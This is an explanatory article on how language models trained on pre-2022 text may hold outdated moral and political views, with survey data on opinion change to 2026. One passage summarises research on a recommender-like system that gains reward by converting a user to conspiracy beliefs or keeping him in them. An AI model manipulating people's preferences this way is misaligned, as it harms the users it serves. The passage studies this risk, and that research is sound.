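# Value staleness in language models trained on pre-2022 text

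## What a text cutoff fixes in a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date when this training text ends, so a model with a 2021 cutoff has no record of who won the 2022 World Cup. The text also contains many opinions about immigration, marriage, work and religion, and these stop at the same date, while public opinion keeps changing.

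An old text cutoff has had a possible use since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Before then, it seemed to be only a defect that newer text would fix. If AI systems now write part of what people read, and so help form what people think, then text from before ChatGPT records human values that language models had barely influenced. This is the reasoning behind the proposal to anchor models in a *pre-2022 corpus*, meaning training text from before AI-written prose became common. The drawback is *value staleness*, the part of the gap between a model's views and the public's that comes from public change since the model's text was written. "Stale" means only that a view is old, since it may be better or worse than the one that replaced it.

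### How a model acquires views

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which developers run passages from the corpus through the model and, at each step, adjust its internal numbers to make the word that came next more probable. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes the objective as correctly predicting how an incomplete text continues. This objective does not distinguish facts from views. A model learns to complete "a family is" the same way it learns to complete "the capital of France is", and the most likely ending depends on who wrote the corpus and when. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an invented exchange in which a model defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children.

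Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and used other language models to label each document. About 5.4 per cent of the pretraining documents took a recognisable political side, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one, depending on the corpus. The researchers then compared the documents' stance on eight policy issues with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The average correlation between data and model was 0.88. For OLMo 3, the only one of the three models with every training stage open to inspection, the correlation was already about 0.9 after pretraining alone. Each correlation rests on only eight points, and the one for the oldest model, Pythia, was not statistically significant.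 A correlation also does not prove that changing the data would change the model. Still, the results are what one would expect if a model absorbs views as it learns to predict text.

A freshly pretrained model (a *base model*) continues text but answers questions badly. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to example requests. Preference optimisation follows: people, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A common version fits a scoring function r to those comparisons. As Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, set it out, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

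exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

so that a lead of one point in score corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. The raters' tastes, with whatever moral and political views colour them, thus become a quantity that the model learns to maximise. Some developers add written principles. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies set values, cites Anthropic's reason for giving its Claude models a "constitution": it states values explicitly, where human feedback leaves them implicit.

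Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it can still change a model's values substantially. OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus is about 4 terabytes, while its fine-tuning set is 3 gigabytes and its preference set is less than one gigabyte. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models separately on two popular datasets and asked them 550 value-laden questions on eleven topics at intervals during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. When a small Llama 3 model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. The same model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, barely changed in neutrality but became 15 points more supportive. Later preference optimisation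 mostly had smaller effects, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express the same values, but one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

Ceron and colleagues trace a model's views to pretraining, while Bhatia and colleagues trace them to fine-tuning. Part of this difference comes from how stances are measured. Base models follow instructions poorly, so their stances look weak when tested, and any later stage seems to add a great deal. Ceron and colleagues also found that the fine-tuning data leaned the same way as the pretraining data but more heavily, with roughly six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Most likely, pretraining supplies the direction of most stances, and post-training determines whether and how strongly the model expresses them.

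Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the neutrality in the WildChat result came from GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the answers in those conversations. If they are right, a developer could pretrain a model on nothing later than 2021 and still give it the habits of a 2023 chatbot by fine-tuning it on WildChat. A text cutoff fixes only what the model can absorb in pretraining, because the example answers, raters and written principles used afterward each have their own date.

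### The case for stopping before 2022

One argument for training on old text concerns quality rather than values. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues argue in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that text gathered from the web after 2022 contains a growing share of AI output, that current methods do not detect and remove it well, and that date stamps are too easy to alter to serve as a filter. They compare pre-2022 text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive radiation detectors value because it lacks fallout. They are worried about *model collapse*, the decay of models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Suppose 1 per cent of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people will contain no red hats about 82 per cent of the time. If a model learns from such a sample and its output halves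 the share of red hats in the data, the next sample of 20 will contain none about 90 per cent of the time, and after enough rounds red hats will disappear from the data.

Burden and colleagues worry about gibberish, and about market power because only established firms hold large stores of old data. If the red hat in the example were a minority opinion, the example would be about values, and rare views would drop out of the record even if nobody had abandoned them.

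The other argument would hold even if people still wrote everything on the web. People who consult AI may come to think differently, and then write down what they think. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this loop mathematically. In the model, one AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes private observations and reports a belief to the adviser, which pools the reports and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The adviser then learns from the inflated beliefs, and the cycle repeats. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the adviser's. When (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1, the group fails, with probability one, to settle on the truth. With 100 people, this happens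 if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

The assumptions are strong: the people in the model never talk to each other, never discount the adviser for having listened to them, and are estimating something that has a correct answer. Moral and political questions often have no agreed answer, so the result about lost variety carries over to them, but the result about error does not. The real-world evidence for that loss of variety is mixed. In logs of chatbot use, Qiu and colleagues found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in users' messages after new GPT versions came out, but in some cases diversity grew over time. The loop is a reasonable worry but not yet an established fact.

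Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give reasons both for and against an early anchor in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They imagine Bob, who hates conspiracy theories but would love them if he became a believer. A system that scores each action by Bob's preferences at the time loses 100 points when it first shows him such material and gains 100 every time afterwards, so over all but the shortest periods it scores higher by converting him. Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences removes that incentive, which is the attraction of an anchor. But if Bob was a believer at the start, the same rule gives the system an incentive to keep him one, a result they call reward lock-in. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which preferences should count, and each either risked unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often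 the best policy. Training on a pre-2022 corpus loosely resembles applying the initial-preferences rule to a whole society. It protects against manipulation after the starting date but offers no way to tell whether that date was a good one.

### Early warnings

Researchers were worried about old norms persisting in language models before ChatGPT was released. In *Mind the Gap*, a 2021 DeepMind study, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues found that models predict new text less well the further it lies beyond their training period. They also noted briefly that public support for the Black Lives Matter movement had grown in 2020, and that a model trained earlier could miss the change and keep producing language that people had since dropped. They warned that careless updating could introduce new prejudice into a model.

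Weidinger and colleagues, also largely at DeepMind, went further the same year, warning of "value lock-in", in which a model trained at one moment may preserve passing norms, creating what the theorist Donna Haraway had called "frozen moments", and may make it harder for social movements to change the language. They wrote that developers must keep updating a model with broader and later data unless they mean it to represent a particular community and time. In their heading, they describe the harm as foreclosing "societal progress", but a frozen model would also preserve a tolerant norm that the public later abandoned. In a third paper that year, *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) wrote that what counts as safe language for chatbots shifts over time, so developers and users need to be able to anticipate changes in values.

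Weidinger and colleagues also described a loop in which models reinforce certain norms, people adopt those norms in their own language, and the norms then become more prominent in future training data. This loop is the reason for distrusting later text. They described it one paragraph after the case for updating, in 2021, before there was much AI-written prose to worry about.

Since then, researchers have worked mostly on updating models' facts. Stanczak and colleagues observed in 2025 that methods for revising a model's factual knowledge had been studied extensively, but that applying them to changing norms remained "underexplored". Their example is remote work, which many employers considered unprofessional before the COVID-19 pandemic and now accept. A model trained mainly on earlier text could keep repeating the old assumption.

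### Measuring the gap

To say how far a model stands from the public, one needs a common scale. The usual one comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, who put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans to nine language models. For each question they read off the probability that the model gave to each answer. These probabilities form the model's *opinion distribution*, and the shares of survey respondents choosing each answer form the public's. The *alignment score* compares them:

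alignment score = average over questions of [1 − WD / (N − 1)]

N is the number of ordered answer options, excluding refusals. WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps they move along the scale. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so dividing by it keeps the score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

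For example, a question might have four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", with a model's answers split 40/30/20/10 per cent and the public's 30/30/20/20. Turning the model's distribution into the public's means moving 10 per cent of the answers three steps, from the first option to the last, so the distance is 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 and the score is 1 − 0.30/3 = 0.90. If the same 10 per cent had moved only to the neighbouring option, the distance would have been 0.10 and the score about 0.97. Measures that ignore the order of the options would treat these cases alike, which is why Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance.

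The scale is compressed, so a drop of a few hundredths can matter. Most of the models that Santurkar and colleagues tested agreed with the general public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. The score doesn't measure which way a model leans, and agreement on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to open conversation. Santurkar and colleagues offered the score as a probe and advised against treating it as a target.

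### Where the gap comes from

A score below 1 does not necessarily mean that a model's values are out of date, because some of the shortfall reflects whose writing the corpus over-represents. Many people write little online or write in languages the corpus barely covers. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the 2021 paper of that name) compared models including GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with surveys from twelve Asian countries and territories. The models matched public opinion fairly well on broad social issues but consistently failed on religion, especially on the views of minority groups. Asking in local languages only partly helped. The surveys date from 2021 and 2024, close enough to the models' training text that changes in public opinion seem unlikely to explain much of the mismatch.

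Post-training adds another mismatch between the opinions a model expresses and those of the public. Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions expressed by base models were closest to those of people with moderate politics and low incomes, while those expressed by OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One feedback-trained model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer. Such a model scores badly against any real population because people in real populations disagree.

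The remaining source of mismatch is the change in public opinion since the cutoff, and only this is value staleness. One can isolate it by holding the model's answers fixed and changing the year of the survey. In the earlier example, the model stands at 40/30/20/10 and today's public at 30/30/20/20, for a score of 0.90. If the public also stood at 40/30/20/10 in the cutoff year, the model matched it perfectly then, and the whole shortfall of 0.10 is staleness. If the public already stood at 30/30/20/20, none of the shortfall is staleness, and newer text would not obviously help. If the public stood at 20/30/20/30, the model scored 0.80 at the cutoff, and its score has since risen because public opinion moved towards its answers.

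## How far public opinion has moved since 2022

We can compare a model's fixed answers with surveys from different years only where pollsters have kept asking the same question in the same words. In the United States, one of the longest such series on moral matters comes from Gallup, which telephones about a thousand adults every May. In the latest round, interviewers spoke to 1,001 adults between 1 and 17 May 2026 (Gallup, 2026). They asked whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid, with the same rights as traditional marriages. They also read out a list of behaviours and asked whether the respondent personally found each one morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether it should be legal.

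### Moral questions in the United States

Support for legal same-sex marriage fell from 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023 to 65 per cent in 2026. Acceptance of several behaviours on the moral list fell by more. The first row below gives the percentage in favour of same-sex marriage, and the others the percentage who called the behaviour morally acceptable.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
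| Legal same-sex marriage | 63 | 71 | 68 | 65 |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 63 | 71 | 64 | 62 |
| Changing one's gender | not asked | 46 (in 2021) | 40 | 38 |
| Birth control | 92 | 92 | 90 | 83 |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 64 | 70 | 67 | 58 |
| Gambling | 68 | 71 | 63 | 57 |
| Abortion | 42 | 52 | 49 | 49 |
| The death penalty | 60 | 55 | 56 | 52 |
| Married people having an affair | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

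Between 2022 and 2026, acceptance fell for all nineteen behaviours that were on Gallup's list in both years, by an average of just under 7 points. For some, acceptance barely changed, falling from 22 to 21 per cent for suicide, from 11 to 9 for human cloning, and from 60 to 57 for wearing fur (Gallup, 2026).

Acceptance also fell for the death penalty, fur and medical testing on animals, which Republicans are readier than Democrats to accept, so a conservative turn alone doesn't explain the change. Acceptance of animal testing fell from 52 to 45 per cent. Not everyone who stopped answering "acceptable" switched to "wrong". On research with embryonic stem cells, "acceptable" fell from 63 to 59 per cent and "wrong" fell from 32 to 29, while more people said that it depends, that it is not a moral issue, or that they had no opinion.

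Using 2022 as the baseline makes the change look larger, because acceptance of many behaviours was at a peak that year. According to Gallup's *Americans Say Birth Control, Divorce Most 'Morally Acceptable'*, ten of the nineteen behaviours in the 2022 poll were at their highest recorded acceptance, counting ties. Since 2019, acceptance of gay or lesbian relations has dropped by one point and support for same-sex marriage has risen by two, but acceptance of gambling, birth control and births outside marriage has fallen well below 2019 levels.

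The falls also differ in timing. Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations fell from 71 to 64 per cent between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed close to that since. Gallup's *Fewer in U.S. Say Same-Sex Relations Morally Acceptable* attributes this mainly to Republicans, whose acceptance fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Most of the fall in acceptance of birth control came between 2025 and 2026 (seven of nine points), as did most of the fall for births outside marriage (nine of twelve). Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* lists five behaviours that dropped by six to nine points in that year. The drop on gay or lesbian relations has appeared in four consecutive polls, while most of the drop on birth control appears in only one, so the first is much better established. In Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, which covers the years to 2025, Gallup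 scientist Frank Newport wrote that it was too early to tell a pause from a turning point, and the 2026 poll then moved further in the same direction.

Since 2022, opinion has shifted more among Republicans than among Democrats, a difference that national figures don't show. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows Republican support for same-sex marriage falling from 55 per cent in 2021 and 2022 to 37 per cent. Support fell six points to 67 per cent among independents and, at 87 per cent, is unchanged since 2022 among Democrats. Jeffrey Jones, a Gallup editor, told Axios that the 2024 election campaign may have played a part (Lotz, 2026, *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*). Acceptance of changing one's gender fell in all three groups, from 22 to 5 per cent among Republicans, 48 to 42 among independents and 67 to 60 among Democrats.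 A model that had learned each group's 2022 views on same-sex marriage perfectly would still describe Democrats correctly today but would overstate Republican support by 18 points.

### Sampling error

Gallup gives a margin of error of plus or minus 4 points at the 95 per cent confidence level for its full sample. If it repeated the poll many times with fresh samples, about 95 results in 100 would land within 4 points of what it would get by asking every adult. A change between two polls has a wider margin, because both polls can be off and in opposite directions. Independent errors combine as squares:

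margin of the change = √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

Gallup (2023) stated the same margin for the 1,011 adults it interviewed that year, so the fall from 71 per cent in 2023 to 65 in 2026 only just exceeds what chance could produce. Because these shares are rounded, the fall between the two polls could be as small as about 5 points. However, the stated margin applies to answers near 50 per cent, and for shares around 65 to 71 the margin of the change is slightly smaller, at about 5.3 points. The polls in between also found 69 and then 68 per cent, which looks more like a gradual decline than one odd sample. The fall is probably real, but the data fit anything from under 1 point to about 11.

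About 750 people answered each item on the 2026 moral list, so the margin of error is 5 points for a single poll and about 7 points for a change between two polls of that size. Eight of the nineteen falls are larger than that, as is the eight-point fall since 2021 on changing one's gender. The three-point falls on abortion, fur and the death penalty could each be chance. The fact that all nineteen items fell together doesn't rule out chance, because largely the same people answered all of them, and a sample that happened to contain too many strict respondents would lower every figure at once.

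Figures for each party group are less reliable because the samples are smaller. In 2023, between 200 and 300 people from each group answered a typical moral item, which gives a margin of error of roughly 9 points. Sampling error helps explain some odd one-year changes in 2026, when acceptance of divorce fell 14 points among independents and rose 12 among Republicans. The 18-point fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage is too large and has lasted too long to dismiss as sampling error.

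Gallup also changed its method slightly by weighting the 2026 sample to match the country's mix of party identification, which it did not do in 2023. If the 2023 sample had too many Democrats, that could have raised the result, and weighting like that used in 2026 would have corrected for this. The published tables do not show how much of the change in results this explains, but it could not have caused the fall among Republicans.

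### Why another poll found 54 per cent

In late July 2026, YouGov asked 1,559 adults for *The Economist* whether same-sex marriage should be legal, and 54 per cent said yes. Christianity Daily's *Support for Same-Sex Marriage Falls to 54%* (2026) compared that figure in its headline with a peak of 71 per cent, which implies a fall of 17 points, but the peak came from Gallup. YouGov's earlier polls had found 55 per cent support in December 2025, January 2026 and March 2026, and 51 per cent in May.

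Most of the gap between the YouGov and Gallup polls comes from respondents who did not take a side. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer, and 13 per cent chose it. Gallup's question named only two answers, and 3 per cent of respondents gave no opinion. Support was 54 per cent at YouGov and 65 per cent at Gallup, while opposition was 32 per cent in both polls. Among respondents who took a side, support was 63 per cent at YouGov (54/86) and 67 per cent at Gallup (65/97). This reduces the gap from 11 points to 4, which sampling error and the remaining differences in wording could explain.

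Tests of language models can have the same problem. A researcher who asked a model YouGov's question and compared the result with Gallup's 2022 figure could find ten points or more of apparent staleness unrelated to the passage of time. The alignment score avoids part of this problem by excluding refusals, but it cannot correct for a change of question. A third series, from the Public Religion Research Institute, shows a fall of roughly the same size as Gallup's, from 69 per cent support in 2022 to 65 per cent.

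### Immigration, abortion and the Middle East

The share of Americans who want less immigration rose sharply after 2022, then fell below its 2022 level. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,001 adults with a margin of error of 4 points, includes a question on whether immigration should stay at its present level, increase or decrease. The share wanting a decrease was 31 per cent in 2021, 38 in 2022, 55 in 2024, 30 in 2025 and 29 in June 2026. Republicans moved most, from 88 per cent wanting a decrease in 2024 to 48 per cent now, according to Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong*.

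A model that matched the 2021 public exactly on this question and had not changed since would have had an alignment score of 0.79 against the 2024 public and 0.99 against the 2026 public, with "increase", "present level" and "decrease" treated as three ordered options. It would have been badly stale in 2024 but closely aligned again in 2026, because public opinion moved back towards its 2021 position. Updating the model on 2024 opinions would have made it a worse match for the 2026 public.

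Question wording matters here too. Stanford Public Pulse's *Legal Immigration* cites a September 2025 survey that asked specifically about *legal* immigration. In that survey, 23 per cent wanted a decrease and 46 per cent preferred the present level, compared with 30 and 38 per cent in Gallup's poll three months earlier.

How far opinion on abortion has moved depends on the pollster. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, a draft of which had become public in May. Gallup asks whether abortion should be legal under any circumstances, only under certain circumstances or never, and then asks the middle group whether they mean most circumstances or only a few. The share choosing "any" or "most" was 45 per cent in 2021, 53 in May 2022 and 48 in 2026. *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion* (Hogenboom-Jones, 2026)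 concluded that the 2022 shift had held. Averaging several polls supports this better than the latest poll alone. The five polls from 2017 to 2021 average 42 per cent and the five since average 50, whereas the 2026 figure is closer to that of 2021 than to that of May 2022.

Pew Research Center (2026) found almost no net movement. Asked whether abortion should be legal or illegal in all or most cases, 61 per cent of Americans chose legal in March 2022, before the draft appeared, 63 per cent in 2024 and 60 per cent in January 2026. An AP-NORC poll reported in PBS's *Most U.S. adults think abortion should be legal* (2025) also put opinion close to its level before the ruling. Pew's respondents choose between "most cases" legal and "most cases" illegal, while Gallup first offers a middle answer, which many who choose it later explain as "only a few". This difference in wording probably accounts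 for much of the 12-point gap between the two pollsters' 2026 results. It may also explain why only Gallup shows a lasting change, although nobody has tested this directly.

Americans' sympathies in the Middle East have moved further than their opinion on any question above. In February 2023, 54 per cent sympathised more with the Israelis and 31 per cent more with the Palestinians, according to AP's *A new Gallup poll shows how Americans' sympathies have shifted*. By February 2026 the figures were 36 and 41 per cent, in a poll of 1,001 adults (see The Republic, 2026, for its dates and sample). The Israelis' 23-point lead had become a 5-point lead for the Palestinians, though Gallup's *Israelis No Longer Ahead in Americans' Middle East Sympathies* (2026) reports that the new lead is not statistically significant.

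The shift in sympathies began in 2019, before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, so text from 2021 would already reflect some of it. Gallup found that independents drove the latest change; Democrats had shifted earlier. Support for an independent Palestinian state alongside Israel barely changed, from 55 per cent of Americans in 2023 to 57 per cent in 2026. A model could therefore be far out of date about which side Americans sympathise with but still accurate about their support for a Palestinian state.

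### Attitudes to AI

AI is an unusual case because text written before 2022 contains little about the kind of AI people now have opinions on. Writers argued at length about automation and intelligent machines, but few had used a chatbot that could write an essay. Since November 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

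The share feeling more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. By August 2023 it was 52 per cent. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since then, so almost all of the increase happened within eight months. Over the full period, the share feeling more excited than concerned halved, from 18 to 9 per cent.

A model that had reproduced the 2021 answers perfectly would score 0.88 against the 2026 public. The error is smaller than one might expect because concerned people already outnumbered excited people by two to one in 2021. Some newer questions have no 2021 answer for comparison. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans thought that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A model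 trained on older text would have to extrapolate these views from what people once said about other technologies.

### Canada and Britain

Canadian opinion on immigration moved in the same direction as American opinion after 2022 but, unlike American opinion, had not returned to its earlier level by 2025. In the Environics Institute's *Focus Canada* survey, the share of people who agreed that there is too much immigration to Canada rose from 27 per cent in 2022 to 44 per cent in 2023 and 58 per cent in 2024, and was still 56 per cent in 2025. A model trained only on text up to 2021 would therefore describe Americans' present views on immigration almost perfectly but would probably miss that this share of Canadians has doubled.

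The National Centre for Social Research asks people in Britain, in its annual *British Social Attitudes* survey, whether transgender people should be able to change the sex recorded on their birth certificates. Agreement fell from 53 per cent in 2019 to 30 per cent in 2022, and to about a quarter the year after. Much of the text in a pre-2022 corpus was written before that fall, so a model trained on it could lag behind British opinion even as of the date the corpus closed. The American question about changing one's gender is about morality rather than documents, so the levels of agreement aren't comparable, but both have fallen.

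### Freezing a view or extending its trend

A developer who knows that a model's text is old might try to correct for age by assuming that opinion kept moving as it had before. Support for same-sex marriage seemed an ideal candidate. In Gallup's table it rose from 50 per cent in May 2012 to 71 in May 2022, or 2.1 points a year. Four more years at that rate gives

71 + 4 × 2.1 = 79.4 per cent

The 2026 poll found 65 per cent. The projection is off by about 14 points, and the 2022 value by 6. The result does not depend on the choice of starting poll. Gallup asked the question twice in 2012, and starting from the November reading of 53 per cent gives a projection of about 79. A straight line fitted through all eleven May readings from 2012 to 2022 gives 80.

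One example chosen after the fact proves little, so the next table applies the same rule from earlier starting years. Each row extends the change over the previous ten years for four more and compares the result with what Gallup then found. Figures are percentages in favour, or errors in percentage points.

| Year of freeze | Value then | Projected four years on | Actual | Error if projected | Error if frozen |
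|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 64 | 71 | 70 | 1 | 6 |
| 2018 | 67 | 78 | 71 | 7 | 4 |
| 2019 | 63 | 72 | 71 | 1 | 8 |
| 2020 | 67 | 76 | 69 | 7 | 2 |
| 2021 | 70 | 77 | 68 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 71 | 79 | 65 | 14 | 6 |

Projection is clearly more accurate than freezing when starting from 2017 or 2019, while the rise was continuing. It is less accurate when starting from 2018, before any reversal, because the rise had slowed. It is also less accurate for every starting year from 2020 onward. Its average error over the six rows is about 7 points, compared with 5 for freezing.

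Some of that difference comes from sampling error, which projection amplifies. The projected figure is 1.4 times the latest reading minus 0.4 times the reading from ten years earlier. If each reading has a margin of error of 4 points, the projection has a margin of about 5.8 points from sampling alone, without counting uncertainty about whether the trend will continue. Freezing the latest reading keeps the margin at 4. Extending a trend improves the estimate only when the trend is strong and persists, and in 2022 nobody could have told from Gallup's table that this one was about to turn. Estimating how often such trends persist would require longer records than this one.

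### What surveys can show about a model

These figures put rough bounds on how stale a model could be. A hypothetical model that perfectly matched the American public on Gallup's nineteen moral questions in 2022, and has not changed since, would have an alignment score of 0.94 against the 2026 public, counting only "acceptable" and "wrong" answers. That overstates the effect of time, because sampling error alone would give two polls of an unchanged public a score of about 0.97. A model's alignment can depend far more on which group's views it absorbed than on when it absorbed them. On same-sex marriage, the hypothetical model would score 0.95, while today's Democrats and Republicans score 0.50 when compared with each other.

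The staleness would also be hard to notice in a model that always gave the most popular answer, because that answer changed between 2022 and 2026 on only one of the nineteen questions. Medical testing on animals went from 52 per cent acceptable and 43 wrong to 45 acceptable and 48 wrong, and the new lead is within sampling error. Feedback-trained models like those Santurkar and colleagues tested put nearly all their probability on one option, so they would match either year's results about equally well, giving the majority answer but getting the size of the minority wrong.

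No real model starts out matching public opinion exactly, and a pre-2022 corpus contains decades of writing, not just the views of 2021. Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's May polls averaged 61 per cent from 2012 to 2021, so a model that blended the views of that decade evenly would have understated public support in 2022 and would be closer to it now. A change of mind among Republicans who rarely publish would show up in a telephone poll long before it showed up in a corpus, if it ever did.

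Outdated views might also show up in ways that no survey option captures, such as which choices a model treats as needing justification when someone asks it about a pregnancy or a wedding. Polls also measure only the public's views, so comparing a model with the public requires asking the model the same questions.

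## How quickly moral and political views usually change

Most moral and political views change more slowly than support for same-sex marriage did. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) measured change in 187 attitudes from a long series of American election studies and 483 from the General Social Survey (GSS), which the University of Chicago has run every year or two since 1972. None had moved further or faster than support for same-sex marriage, which rose from 11.6 per cent in 1988 to 59.2 per cent in 2016, or 1.7 points a year. Opinion on abortion is closer to the norm. The share of Americans who thought that a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to get a legal abortion fell from 48.9 per cent in 1972 to 43.9 per cent in 2016.

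### Drift after one, five and ten years

*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) tested how well the 2018 answers to 63 moral questions in the GSS could be forecast from earlier rounds. One method assumed no change, which is in effect what a frozen model does. Another extended each question's past trend. The paper reports average squared errors, and their square roots give a typical error in percentage points.

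| Last survey used | Years before 2018 | Typical error if frozen | Typical error if trend extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 2014 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 2012 | 6 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 8 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

The errors include sampling error, which probably accounts for a good part of the two-year figure. Squaring also gives extra weight to the few questions that moved a lot. A reasonable estimate of drift on an American moral question is one or two points after a year, five or six after five years, and seven or eight after ten. The one-year and ten-year figures are extrapolations, and every row ends in 2018, after a period when views on gay rights were moving fast. By this standard, the average fall of just under 7 points on Gallup's moral list between 2022 and 2026 is large for four years.

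Extending the trend was more accurate than assuming no change over every interval, whereas for same-sex marriage it was less accurate from 2020 onward. Trends on moral questions therefore tend to persist, but any one of them can change direction. The advantage was much smaller when Strimling and colleagues forecast the next GSS round, conducted in 2020 and 2021. The typical error was 5.4 points when they extended the trend and 5.7 when they assumed no change. The pandemic had forced the GSS to replace face-to-face interviews with an online questionnaire, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent, so some of the apparent change may reflect a difference in who answered.

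### Older generations giving way to younger ones

Public opinion can change without anyone changing their mind. Older people die, younger people reach adulthood, and if the two groups disagree, the national figure moves. Sociologists call this *cohort replacement*, a cohort being the people born in a given span of years. Suppose newcomers replace 2 per cent of adults each year, and support for some view is 30 points higher among the newcomers than among the people they replace. National support then rises by

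0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points a year

which comes to 3 points after five years and 6 after ten.

The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* gives a real case with the same gap. In 1972, 55 per cent of Americans born before 1928 wanted to ban communist books from public libraries, compared with 25 per cent of those aged 26 or younger. Over the next 47 years the national share fell from 42 per cent to about 25, or just under 0.4 points a year, while views within each cohort barely moved. The pace was slower than in the worked example because the gap shrinks once the oldest cohorts have died and those dying are less likely to support a ban. Generational replacement eventually stops changing the national share unless each new generation differs from the last.

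Cohort replacement can't explain the six-point fall in support for same-sex marriage between 2022 and 2026. At 0.6 points a year, it would change support by only 2.4 points over four years. With 8% of adults replaced, a six-point fall would require the newcomers to be 75 points less supportive than the people they replaced (6 ÷ 0.08). Younger cohorts have been more accepting of same-sex relationships than older ones, so replacement should have raised support. If the newcomers were 30 points more supportive, support among the adults who were there throughout would have had to drop by about 9 points.

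### Whether adults change their minds

To find out whether individuals change, researchers use *panel surveys*, which ask the same people the same questions several times. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from three GSS panels between 2006 and 2014, in which each person was interviewed three times over four years. It compared two explanations for why people's answers differ between rounds. In the first, *active updating*, people adopt a new view and keep it until something else changes it. In the second, *settled dispositions*, each person has a fixed view, and their answers vary around it because of mood, recent news or a misread question.

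The accounts differ in what they predict about the third answer:

third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

If people settle into new views, their second answer predicts the third better than their first does, and φ rises towards 1. If their answers only fluctuate around a stable view, the first two predict the third equally well, and φ is 0.5. The other number, β, measures how predictable the third answer is overall.

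One GSS question asks whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched sides between the first and second rounds. If none of them had changed their minds for good, and each was equally likely to give either answer in the third round, about 129 would have repeated their new answer. In fact, 147 did, an excess of 18 people, or less than 1 per cent of the sample. This count is somewhat conservative, because some of the 129 may also have changed their minds for good. If everyone who had changed for good kept their new answer, and half of the other switchers did too, then about 37 people, or 1.6 per cent of the sample, had changed for good.

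That question showed more updating than most. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, and there was no question on which the evidence pointed to lasting change in more than 5 per cent of people. On some questions, only people under 30 updated. All six questions on gay rights showed updating, which fits how unusually fast views on gay rights shifted. Support for legalising marijuana also rose quickly in those years, but few people made a lasting change of mind, and Kiley and Vaisey attribute the rise mainly to replacement.

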